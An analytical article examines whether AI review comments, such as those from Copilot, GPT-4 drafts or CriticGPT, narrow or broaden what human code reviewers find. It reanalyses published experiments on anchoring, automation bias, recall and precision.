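# How AI review comments change what human code reviewers look at, find and accept

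## Code review with an AI reviewer, and what anchoring means

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a change to a program before it goes into the main code. Teams use it to catch defects, keep code easy to maintain and spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. Many teams now add an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the same change and comments on it, often before any colleague has looked. Here, "AI comment" means any such comment, whether it concerns particular lines or the change as a whole. Under the usual settings, a person still decides whether the change goes in. Researchers have borrowed several terms from psychology to discuss how AI comments affect that person's search for defects.

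### One pull request from start to finish

A pull request is a code change submitted for review before it is merged or rejected. On GitHub, a widely used platform for storing and sharing code, it is a web page showing the old and new lines with a thread of comments. The author can request reviews from colleagues and from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Copilot labels each of its comments High, Medium or Low severity. According to GitHub, a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, and teams can set it to run automatically on every pull request, so the AI comments will often be on the page before a colleague opens it.

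The human reviewer then reads the change, writes comments and either approves it or asks for revisions. The author revises, and the process repeats. Copilot does not answer replies to its comments, and when it reviews a change again it may repeat a comment that somebody has already dismissed, so people have to decide for themselves whether a doubtful comment is right.

By default, a Copilot review does not count as an approval. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a change needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which the human reviewer may well read before forming a view.

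AI output can meet the human reviewer in three places:

- **A draft review to edit.** The reviewer receives a complete AI-written review and turns it into a final one by keeping, rewording, deleting or adding comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, used this arrangement in the controlled experiment that set off the present debate.
- **Comments already posted on the change.** The reviewer writes a separate review but can see the AI comments while doing so. Human reviewers have long worked this way with each other's comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, contrast it with scientific peer review, where referees normally judge a paper independently, at least to begin with.
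- **A one-click suggested fix.** The AI comment comes with replacement code, and a person can put that code into the change with a click or two.

If the reviewer does nothing, an AI comment in their draft goes out as part of their own review. A comment the AI has already posted remains the AI's, and the reviewer still has to write something. Unlike a comment, which only asks for a change, a suggested fix changes the program itself, but only once somebody accepts it.

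*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI that assists a human reviewer, AI that covers some of a review's concerns, and full automation. Anchoring can't occur under full automation because no person reviews the change.

### An example with two bugs

Suppose a public library adds 30 lines of code to its software to calculate what a borrower owes at the end of the month. The fine is 50 cents per book for each day overdue, up to 10 euros per borrower per month. The borrower owes any unpaid balance from earlier months on top of that. Starting at line 6, the new code goes through the borrower's books one by one and adds up the fines. At line 27, it adds the old balance.

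The code has two bugs. Line 9 checks whether today is *on or after* the due date instead of *after* it, so a book due today counts as late. Line 22 applies the 10-euro limit to each book instead of to the borrower's total, so someone with four very late books could owe 40 euros for the month.

The AI posts two comments. Its comment on line 9 is correct. On line 6, it warns that the program will crash if the borrower has no books on loan, and suggests returning zero immediately in that case. This warning is false, because with no books to go through, the program moves on to the later lines. The fix would also stop the calculation before line 27, so a borrower who has returned everything but still owes 8 euros from the spring would appear to owe nothing.

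Lines 6 and 9 are flagged code, meaning lines that an AI comment points at. The other 28 lines are unflagged, and one of them contains the more serious bug.

### Four things that can happen to the reviewer

The AI comments may first shift the reviewer's attention, so the reviewer studies lines 6 and 9 closely and skims the rest. This shift is not yet a mistake, since a quick look may be enough to catch the problem at line 22. It is also hard to observe, because researchers can record which lines a reviewer comments on, but a reviewer may read a line carefully without commenting on it.

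If the reviewer misses the bug at line 22 because the AI did not flag it, that is an omission error. The term comes from research on automated aids in aviation and similar work. Skitka's *Automation*, a report written for NASA, defines omission errors as cases where people fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it. Some reviewers would overlook line 22 even without the AI, so a count of missed bugs cannot show how many reviewers the AI review misled. To measure that, a study of code review needs a comparison group that works without the AI. Skitka made this kind of comparison in a simulated flight task, where two groups faced the same events but only one had a monitoring aid.

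A commission error is the opposite failure, in which the reviewer acts on a wrong comment or suggested fix. Here the reviewer might keep the false warning about line 6, which would waste some of the author's time, or accept the fix, which would wipe out old debts. Skitka points out that commission errors are only possible when there is an aid to follow, so a group working without one can't provide a baseline for them. Software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions is a close parallel. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of medical students using such software, counted undetected prescribing errors as omissions and accepted false alerts as commissions.

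The last outcome is the total number of defects found, which is what a team cares about most. It can stay the same while the other three change. A reviewer working alone might catch the bug in the 10-euro limit at line 22 but miss the one in the date check at line 9. With the AI comments on the page, the same reviewer might confirm the bug at line 9 and never get to line 22. The total is one defect either way, but with the AI comments the more serious bug stays in the code. If the reviewer also accepts the false fix, the review has removed one defect and added another.

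### How to count what a review finds

Two measures summarise a review. Recall is the share of real defects that a reviewer flags. Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that are real defects. Both apply to people and to AI reviewers:

recall = real defects flagged ÷ all real defects

precision = real defects flagged ÷ all flags

In the library example, the AI flags one of the two real defects, so its recall is 50%, and one of its two comments is correct, so its precision is also 50%. A human reviewer who accepts both comments and adds none has the same figures. Rejecting the false warning raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 50%, because the reviewer can find the other defect only by searching the code the AI didn't flag.

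To calculate recall, researchers have to know how many defects the code contains, which nobody knows for ordinary software. Experimenters therefore often insert defects themselves, called seeded defects, and count how many of them reviewers find. Tufano and colleagues did this, leaving out bugs that would be too easy to spot, such as ones that crash the program. Seeding helps less with measuring precision, because the program may also contain defects that nobody planted. A comment that matches no seeded defect may still be correct, so someone has to judge each of these comments individually.

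Recall also gives a rough way to tell whether AI comments have narrowed a reviewer's search. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds half of the defects in a set of changes, and the AI also flags half. If the reviewer searches as thoroughly as before and accepts every correct AI comment, and if the two miss defects independently, the pair should find 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%. If the reviewer only checks the AI comments, the pair finds 50%. The 75% benchmark is too high if the person and the AI tend to miss the same difficult bugs, which seems likely in practice, but it shows why a study needs to measure what each finds alone. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for this kind of design, comparing human-only, AI-only and hybrid review.

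### Anchoring, automation bias and priming

Anchoring began as a finding about how people estimate numbers. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described how people start from an initial value and adjust it, usually by too little. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65.

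The idea of anchoring has to be stretched to fit code review. A review contains a few things that resemble estimates, such as how serious a bug is, and a High label might well pull that judgement upwards. But a review is mostly a list of places and problems, so anchoring here means that the reviewer lets the AI's review set the scope or content of their own. Any pull towards the number on the wheel was plainly an error, because that number carried no information. An AI review does carry information, so a reviewer who stays close to a good one may be acting sensibly. Similarity between the two reviews is therefore not enough to show a harmful bias.

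Automation bias is relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In the standard definition, by Skitka's collaborator Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). It leads to two kinds of error, omission and commission. Automation bias occurs only when a person leaves part of the work to an aid, whereas anchoring can arise from any starting point, whatever its source.

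Availability priming relies on what Tversky and Kahneman called "availability", the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Seeing an overturned car by the road, for instance, makes accidents seem more likely for a while. Spadini and colleagues applied this idea to code reviewers who see an earlier comment about one type of bug. Based on the literature, they expected these reviewers to find more bugs of that type and fewer of other types.

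Studies of software work use these words loosely. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, describe anchoring as over-reliance on an initial way of implementing something, which concerns writing code more than reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) raises automation bias as a question about people who review pull requests written by AI. There the AI has produced the code under inspection, and there may be no AI comments at all. The distinctions are worth keeping, because the three mechanisms lead to different expectations in the library example:

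| Mechanism | The bug at line 22, which no comment flags | The false warning at line 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Easily missed, because the final review stays close to the two comments it started from | Tends to survive, perhaps in softened form |
| Automation bias | Easily missed, because the reviewer takes the lack of a comment as a sign that the line is fine | Accepted without a check |
| Availability priming | Harder to notice, because it is a different type of bug from those in the comments | No clear expectation |

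An experimenter could separate priming from anchoring and automation bias by adding a second faulty date check to the example, on an unflagged line. Priming should help the reviewer find it, since the comment on line 9 has just brought that type of mistake to mind. Anchoring and automation bias give no reason to expect such help. The experimenter could then separate those two by showing the same comments under a colleague's name. Anchoring should persist, but automation bias should weaken if the reviewer no longer believes that a machine has checked the code.

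### Three views

One view is that AI comments narrow the human search, because reviewers check the flagged lines and neglect the rest. Another is that the comments help a team find more, because the AI catches defects that people miss and leaves them more time for difficult questions. A third is that the effect depends on how and when the reviewer sees the comments. The first two can both be true: if the pair in the calculation above found 60% of the defects, that would be more than the reviewer finds alone but less than the two should find if both searched fully.

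## The case that AI comments narrow the human reviewer's search

One respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer in industrial use, feared that reviewers would stop searching for themselves because "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Most of the evidence that something like this happens comes from a single experiment, which Tufano and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented in May 2025 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Their AI reviewer was ChatGPT Plus, running the GPT-4 model of early 2024.

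### Three starting points for the same review

The researchers prepared six small programs in Java and Python, including a stopwatch, a to-do list, a maze generator and a number converter. They inserted 48 defects, about four in each version of a program. They aimed for the mix that reviewers find in real projects, where roughly three-quarters of problems affect how easy the code is to maintain but don't change what the program visibly does. Some of the defects were still serious. For instance, the number converter used base 8 to produce hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16.

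Professional developers reviewed these programs under three conditions. In the manual condition, they started with an empty review. In the GPT-4 condition, they started with a review that ChatGPT had written in response to a one-line prompt. These reviews listed 8.8 issues on average, ranging from none for the Python stopwatch to 14 for the Java maze generator, and included an average of 42% of the seeded defects. In the third condition, they started with a complete review, which named every seeded defect to simulate an AI reviewer that finds them all. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it so that it would pass for AI output.

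Both kinds of AI review appeared in the developer's code editor as a draft, which the developer edited and submitted.

The researchers assigned three reviews to each of 40 developers, and 32 developers completed a total of 96. To compare the conditions on the same programs, the researchers kept 72 of these reviews, 24 per condition, from 29 developers. Only 18 of the 29 contributed a review in every condition, so the comparison is partly between reviews by the same person and partly between reviews by different people. Two researchers read every review and counted the issues in it, since one comment can raise several, and they disagreed about only three of the 72.

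The main results below are averages per review, except for the number of distinct lines, which is a total for all 24 reviews, and the shares of seeded defects in the first two columns, which are medians.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Draft issues that the reviewer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
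| Distinct lines with a comment | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Seeded defects in the final review | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Total time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### Longer reviews, mostly made of AI comments

Developers who started from the GPT-4 review reported about four more issues than those who started from nothing. The difference is statistically significant, even after the researchers adjust for the program, the language and the developer's experience. Developers who started from the complete review reported about two more, which could be chance. Reviews in the GPT-4 condition were also much longer, at 27.8 sentences against 16.3.

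Most of the extra material came from the AI. Reviewers kept 7.1 of the 8.8 issues in the GPT-4 drafts, or 81%. Tufano and colleagues report a higher average, 89%, probably because they averaged the percentages of individual reviews. Reviewers removed almost none of the AI's comments from the complete review.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers considered most of the AI's issues valid. They may be right, but developers kept a comment simply by not deleting it, so the count of kept issues includes any that a developer never properly checked. It also includes comments that are true but hardly worth making, which a reviewer would have little reason to delete. For example, one GPT-4 comment called the logic of a method "sound" and suggested that it "might benefit from comments explaining the rationale for each case".

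### Where the comments fell

The claim that AI comments narrow the search rests mainly on which lines reviewers commented on. The average review covered about as many lines with a GPT-4 draft as without one. But together, the 24 manual reviews covered 484 distinct lines, while the 24 that began with a GPT-4 draft covered 371, or 23% fewer.

Both results can be true because reviewers' choices of lines can overlap. Suppose two people each comment on 20 lines of a program. If they pick entirely different lines, they cover 40 between them. If both take the same 12 lines from an AI draft and their other 8 differ, each still comments on 20 lines, but their choices vary less and together they cover only 28.

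For the Java version of the number converter, Tufano and colleagues show three reviews from the manual condition and three from the GPT-4 condition. The three developers without AI raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented. The three who started with the GPT-4 draft raised three such issues, and one of them raised none. The researchers picked this example, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is across all the programs.

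Less variety in what reviewers look at does the most harm when several people review the same change. A second reviewer is useful largely because they look at things the first one passed over, so they add less if both start from the same AI comments. When only one person reviews each change, as on many teams, the lost variety matters only if the AI directs that person to worse lines than they would have chosen themselves.

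The AI drafts seem to have moved reviewers' comments to different lines as well as concentrating them on fewer lines. The overlaps that Tufano and colleagues report imply that the GPT-4 group commented on only 134 of the 484 lines that drew comments in the manual condition, and on 237 lines that nobody in the manual condition had mentioned. It is unclear how unusual this difference is, because two groups of reviewers working without AI would also have differed from each other, and the experiment had only one such group.

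Some of the pooled result is to be expected when developers start from AI drafts. Those who keep the same AI comments will cover the same lines, even if they search the rest of the program as hard as ever. But if they did search that hard, each review should also have covered more lines than a manual one, because the reviewer's own comments would be added to the AI's. Tufano and colleagues saw no clear increase. Together, the two results suggest that the AI's comments replaced some of the reviewers' own.

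The evidence for this is fairly weak. The estimated difference in coverage between the GPT-4 and manual conditions is 5 lines per review, with a standard error of 12, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between 18 fewer lines and 28 more. The researchers report no statistical test for the gap between 484 and 371. A few comments that each span many lines could also shift the totals.

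### How many of their own findings did reviewers lose?

Issue counts are another way to look for narrowing. Final reviews in the GPT-4 condition contained 11.8 issues on average, of which 7.1 came from the AI draft, so reviewers added about 4.7 of their own. Reviewers without AI reported 7.7, so at first sight the draft led each reviewer to find about three fewer issues.

This overstates the loss. Some of the 7.1 issues from the draft were surely ones that the reviewer would have found without help. In a manual review such an issue counts as the reviewer's own, while in the GPT-4 condition it counts as the AI's, even if the reviewer has searched just as hard. What matters is the overlap, meaning the share of a reviewer's unaided findings that the AI draft also contains. With a full search, a reviewer should add

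expected additions = 7.7 × (1 − overlap)

If the overlap is about 39%, the formula gives the 4.7 additions that the reviewers actually made, and the apparent loss disappears.

Tufano and colleagues did not measure the overlap, but two of them later helped measure something close to it. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, collected 447 comments in which human reviewers had asked for improvements to open-source projects. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the same model, review the same code. It made the same recommendation in 45 cases (10%). The total rises to 103 (23%) if we include cases where it identified the same problem but was vague or proposed a different fix.

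Those percentages are probably too low for the earlier experiment. Reviewers on a real project know things about the rest of the code that the model did not see, because Crupi and colleagues gave it one file at a time. In a small, self-contained program, a person and an AI have much the same information and should agree more often. The GPT-4 drafts contained 42% of the seeded defects, so 42% is a reasonable guess at a higher overlap. The apparent loss depends heavily on which figure one uses:

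| Assumed overlap | Basis | Own issues expected | Shortfall, given 4.7 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The simple subtraction | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| 10% | Full matches in the later study | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 23% | Full and partial matches in the later study | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 42% | Share of seeded defects in the GPT-4 drafts | 4.5 | none |

A loss of one or two findings per review therefore seems plausible, but so does no loss. To find out which is right, someone would have to match each issue in the manual reviews against the AI draft for the same program. Tufano and colleagues have published their data, so this may be possible without a new experiment.

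A similar check on the complete review gives evidence against narrowing. That draft named only seeded defects, four on average. Reviewers kept all four and added 5.6 issues of their own. Reviewers in the manual condition reported 7.7 issues. They typically found half of the seeded defects, so about two of the 7.7 were seeded and about 5.7 were not. Developers who started from the complete review therefore reported nearly as many issues beyond the seeded defects as developers who started from nothing.

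The calculation is rough because it treats a median as an average, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers simply stop looking once they have an AI review. Length may be part of the explanation, since a developer may feel that a review starting with four comments needs more work than one starting with nine. The experiment did not isolate the effect of length, because the two drafts also differed in quality.

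### Seeded defects and their severity

The GPT-4 draft made no visible difference to the share of seeded defects that reviewers found. The median was 50% both with and without it. Since the drafts already reported 42% of the defects on average, Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers found hardly any of those that GPT-4 had missed. The defects were not trivial to find, as developers found every seeded defect in only 12 of the 48 reviews done without the complete draft.

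A result of "no difference" can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the experiment was too small to measure it. The researchers' statistical model estimates how the GPT-4 draft changes the odds of finding a seeded defect (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it). The estimated change in log odds is −0.004, which is practically zero, but its standard error is 0.351. The 95% range runs from about −0.69 to 0.68, which corresponds to between about half and twice the odds of a manual review.

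For a reviewer who finds half of the defects unaided, this range runs from finding a third of them to finding two thirds. The data are therefore compatible with an AI draft that does considerable harm and with one that helps a good deal. The real range may be wider, because a hurried reviewer tends to miss several defects in the same program, so the defects in one review aren't fully independent evidence. Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may be too small and ask for replications.

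Two developers from outside the study, with 16 and 7 years of programming experience, rated the severity of the issues from 1 (need not be fixed before approval) to 3 (must be fixed). The seeded defects averaged 2.2, the additional issues people found without AI averaged 1.8, and the additional issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. The seeded defects were significantly more severe than the rest, but the gap between the human and AI issues was small.

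These ratings are less reliable than they look. The two raters gave opposite scores for only 5% of the issues, but their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also rated the seeded defects as worded in the complete review, which the researchers had written. The comment on the hexadecimal mistake, for example, begins "There is a critical bug", so the raters could see how severe the writer thought it was.

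As the paper's abstract fairly states, reviewers with GPT-4 drafts identified more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. The conclusion goes further, stating that starting from a ChatGPT review "leads to less severe issues being identified compared to manual reviews". The results support this in the sense that the average issue in a review became less severe, because GPT-4 added many minor ones. They don't support the claim that reviewers found fewer severe issues, which a reader could easily take the sentence to mean, since reviewers found the same median share of seeded defects in both conditions.

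### Time and confidence

Tufano and colleagues found no evidence that AI drafts save reviewers time. Manual reviews took 42 minutes on average, compared with 56 with the GPT-4 draft and 57 with the complete one. The medians were 37, 42 and 50 minutes, in the same order. None of the differences is statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings because of obvious measurement errors, so the experiment can't show that AI drafts slow reviewers down.

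Developers with the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote a review from scratch. This suggests that AI comments could narrow a reviewer's search without any bias, because a reviewer with limited time or patience who spends longer checking comments has less left for the other lines. It is uncertain whether that happened here, since the developers set their own pace and those with drafts did not finish any sooner.

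On a scale from 1 to 5, developers rated their confidence in the submitted review at 3.5 without AI, 3.7 with the GPT-4 draft and 3.8 with the complete draft, and again the differences may be due to chance. Yet final reviews that began with the complete draft usually contained every seeded defect, while those that began with the GPT-4 draft typically contained half. A team therefore can't rely on its reviewers to sense when an AI review has left something out.

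### Other reasons for caution

The experiment recorded what people commented on but not what they looked at. Over 50 hours of activity, the editor logged which files developers opened and edited, but not which lines they read. The experiment therefore shows that AI drafts changed where reviewers comment, but the shift in attention is an inference.

An eye tracker could test that inference. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which participants reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers varied whether code was labeled as AI-written. They did not give participants an AI's review of the code, so the study doesn't test the inference.

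The experiment also cannot separate anchoring from automation bias. Both drafts looked AI-written, and no group received the same comments under a colleague's name, so the results do not show how much of the effect depended on the comments coming from a machine.

The set-up also differs from ordinary work in ways that could push the result in either direction:

- The developers reviewed small programs that they had not seen before. The Java number converter runs to little more than 100 lines. In a large change, nobody can read every line with equal care, so AI comments might steer reviewers more. On the other hand, reviewers who know a project well have their own ideas about where it tends to break.
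- The AI comments arrived as part of the developer's own draft. Where an AI posts its comments separately, reviewers may feel less inclined to treat them as the skeleton of their own review.
- GPT-4 worked from a one-line prompt. A more careful set-up might have caught more defects or left out the trivial comments, which would have changed both what reviewers kept and how long they spent on it.
- Tufano and colleagues note that some of the developers may never have used an AI reviewer before. Such people have had no chance to learn how much it misses.

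The last of these has probably changed the most since the experiment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that only 1% had no experience with AI review. Asked how they respond to AI comments on changes they review, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid. If they do, experienced users may be less willing than the developers in the experiment to let a doubtful comment stand. But checking the comments doesn't cover code that the AI didn't flag.

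### How later work has used the result

No replication of the three-condition design appears to have been published by December 2026, so researchers still cite the original, some of them carefully. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find bugs in code changes, uses the experiment as its evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. It reports that the AI drafts redirected attention and led to more low-severity findings, but did not improve confidence, time taken or the detection of serious issues. This summary is close to what the experimenters measured, except for the word "attention".

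Crupi and colleagues, who ran the original study, now make stronger claims. They call it "counterproductive" to give reviewers an AI review as a starting point, and say that it pushes reviewers to focus only on the places the AI has pointed to. But reviewers in the GPT-4 condition added nearly five issues of their own, so they can't have focused only on those places. "Counterproductive" is also stronger than the evidence supports, since these reviewers found as many seeded defects as the others and reported more issues overall. The AI drafts could be called unhelpful, because they brought no measurable gain on the seeded defects and gave authors longer reviews to read. Based on the original result, the group advises teams to bring in the AI review only after a person has finished their own.

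Crupi and colleagues also show why narrowing would be harmful if it occurs. In their sample, GPT-4 Turbo missed more than three quarters of the improvements that human reviewers had asked for, even counting partial matches. It did no better on simple requests, such as renaming a method, than on ones that required wider knowledge of the project. A reviewer who looked only at what that model flagged would have missed most of what people normally contribute to a review. The figure comes from one model with a short prompt and a limited view of the code, so it is not direct evidence about the much stronger AI reviewers that teams use now.

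In the *Level Up!* survey, 57% of the developers who answered the question about AI comments said they had used them to understand a pull request or to guide their attention. This fits the first step of the narrowing argument, that comments steer reviewers towards some parts of a change. The steering may not be harmful, because a developer who doesn't know where to begin in a large change may find more problems with the comments' guidance.

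## The case that AI comments help reviewers find more defects

Reviewers who work alone miss many defects, which is the main reason to expect AI comments to help. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers without AI typically found half of the seeded defects. Reviewers can do much worse on security flaws. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them experienced developers, review a code change with two such flaws. The code wrote sensitive user data to a log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Of the 33 participants who received no special instructions, one noticed the logging flaw and seven noticed the use of MD5.

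The other 117 participants were instructed to do a security review, and about 46% and 62% of them found the two flaws. Participants without this instruction who missed the logging flaw mostly said they had been focusing on other things, such as the structure of the code. Those who missed the MD5 flaw most often said they lacked the knowledge to spot it. An AI comment could help in both cases, by raising a type of problem the reviewer wasn't thinking about and by supplying facts the reviewer doesn't know.

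But more guidance doesn't always help. Some participants also received a security checklist, one version of which was tailored to the two flaws, but they did no better than those who only knew to look for security problems. An AI comment is more specific than a checklist because it points to a line and describes the problem there.

### Checking a defect and finding one

A candidate defect should also be quicker to check than to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and give bugs in code as an example. In the library program, a reviewer working alone has to remember that the 10-euro limit applies to each borrower and then notice that line 22 applies it to each book. If an AI comment points this out, the reviewer only has to check line 22 against the rule.

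Some evidence for this comes from outside programming. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people either answered exam questions themselves or assessed critiques of an AI's answers. Assessing critiques generally took no longer than answering, and on one English exam the average time fell from 22 minutes to 15.

A false comment can take longer to check than a true one. To dismiss the warning about line 6, the reviewer has to work out what the program does when a borrower has no books. The time that AI comments save therefore depends on the AI's precision, which is the share *p* of its comments that are correct. If checking a comment takes *c* minutes on average, the reviewer spends *c* ÷ *p* minutes for each real defect. Checking comments is faster than searching only if *c* ÷ *p* is less than the time the reviewer needs to find a defect alone. If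 half of the comments are correct, for example, checking one has to take less than half as long as finding a defect alone.

### An early test with text summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI critiques on text. They gave paid workers a passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. In half of the conditions, the workers also saw up to eight critiques from an AI model and could copy any of them into their list. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide.

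Workers with AI critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% for workers without AI. Workers could have reported more flaws simply by accepting everything the AI suggested, so the people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the other reported flaws were real. They considered a similar share valid in both groups, 71% with AI and 73% without. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but workers with AI also reported more major and critical ones, and they took only slightly longer.

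These workers relied heavily on the AI, copying about as many of its critiques as unaided workers wrote in total. This implies that they contributed only about half as many of their own. Some of that drop must be overlap, where the AI had already raised a point the worker would have made, as with the GPT-4 drafts in code review. Whatever explains the rest, workers still found more of the planted flaws with the AI than without it.

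The result may not carry over to code. Saunders and colleagues told the workers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may have made the unaided group easier to beat. They had also trained the AI on critiques from the same pool of workers, so it had learned to point out the kinds of flaws these workers looked for. Reviewers can usually confirm a flaw in a summary by looking at the passage, but to check a claim about code they may need to understand how several functions work together.

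### CriticGPT and its human partners

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that the team trained to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. The contractors whose ratings OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT were missing mistakes in its answers, and OpenAI wanted to help them. CriticGPT is very old by the standards of late 2026, but the experiment is still one of the few to compare people alone, an AI reviewer alone, and the two together.

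To produce training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in code review. They then ranked several AI critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques identified it.

For the comparison of people and teams, contractors wrote critiques of short programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. Some started with an empty form, and others with a form that already contained a CriticGPT critique, much like the draft reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

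Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written each one. They rated whether each critique missed any clear and severe problems, whether it contained invented problems or trivial complaints, and how good it was overall.

| | Contractor alone | CriticGPT alone | Contractor with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Lowest | Higher | About the same as CriticGPT alone |
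| Invented problems and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |
| How often raters preferred it to a critique by a contractor alone | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

The 60.4% figure is clearly above the 50% we would expect if the AI made no difference. Its 95% range, calculated from the narrower range in the paper, is roughly 56% to 65%. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That description is generous, because the raters were choosing the better of two critiques, and the figure does not mean that people with CriticGPT found more bugs in 60% of cases.

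The programs in this comparison contained bugs that an earlier contractor had noticed. McAleese and colleagues found such bugs easier to spot and less severe than the ones contractors had inserted, so we can learn little from the team results about bugs that people tend to overlook. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT did both catch many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to contractors making fewer comments when they worked without AI. They add that contractors sometimes didn't know a particular Python library and that some of the bugs were hard to find.

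### Why both sides can cite the same experiment

Contractors missed fewer serious problems with CriticGPT than without it, and they removed some of its false claims. These results support using AI comments, but the way the contractors worked could also support the worry that such comments narrow a reviewer's search. They often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. With their changes, the critiques were more accurate than CriticGPT's own, but no more comprehensive. If the contractors had also searched the code fully themselves, the critiques should have covered more problems, unless they and CriticGPT missed the same bugs.

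This suggests, but does not prove, that contractors searched less. They wrote few comments even without an AI critique to start from, so the critique may have left them little to add. They may also have deleted some correct comments, making their critiques less comprehensive, and made up for it with bugs they found themselves. To settle this, we would need to know how many of the bugs in the joint critiques came from the contractor alone.

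The CriticGPT experiment seems to contradict the one by Tufano and colleagues, where the AI draft did not help developers find more seeded defects. One likely explanation is that the AI was better than the reviewers at finding defects in the CriticGPT experiment but not in the other. A reviewer who only checks AI comments can find at most what the AI found. The GPT-4 drafts covered 42% of the seeded defects on average, while developers without AI typically found 50%, so relying on the drafts could not have improved their results. CriticGPT's critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, so a contractor could find more defects while searching less, by checking its comments and keeping the right ones.

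The reviewers may also have differed. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform their models, and that they tested the contractors OpenAI normally employed. A developer who knows a project well would be harder to improve on than a contractor reading an unfamiliar snippet.

In a less-known test in the same paper, critiques from an early version of the AI made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy. The contractors saw one correct and one incorrect solution to a difficult programming problem, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code. The researchers had generated many solutions to get suitable pairs, but only one critique of each solution, and they suspect that the remaining bugs were too hard for the critic to find. This test matters because an automatic check established which solution was correct, whereas the main comparison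 depended on other contractors' opinions of the critiques.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to look for mistakes that people had missed. They had it comment on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise, contractors re-reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

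The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general, so AI comments may not have made people four times as likely to notice a serious mistake. How much the comments helped depends on the share of answers CriticGPT objected to, which the paper does not give. If it objected to a quarter of them, the contractors would have confirmed serious problems in 6% of all the answers (24% of a quarter), no more than the second look found without AI. If it objected to most of them, it uncovered many more mistakes than a second person would have.

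The contractors also had different tasks, with one group deciding whether a particular criticism was justified and the other rating the answer afresh. People may agree with a plausible criticism even if they would have rated the answer highly themselves. A fairer test would give two groups of contractors the same answers that CriticGPT had criticized and show the critiques to only one group.

Even so, the result shows that CriticGPT could find real mistakes in work that a person had approved. It is weaker evidence about code review, because most of the answers did not involve code.

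### What an AI adds to real code reviews

If people and AI notice different things, together they could find much more than either would alone. In the most direct study of this on real pull requests, by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo fully matched only 10% of the human reviewers' recommendations. To identify these recommendations, the researchers started with 739 comments and discarded 292 that did not clearly suggest an improvement (such as "thanks!").

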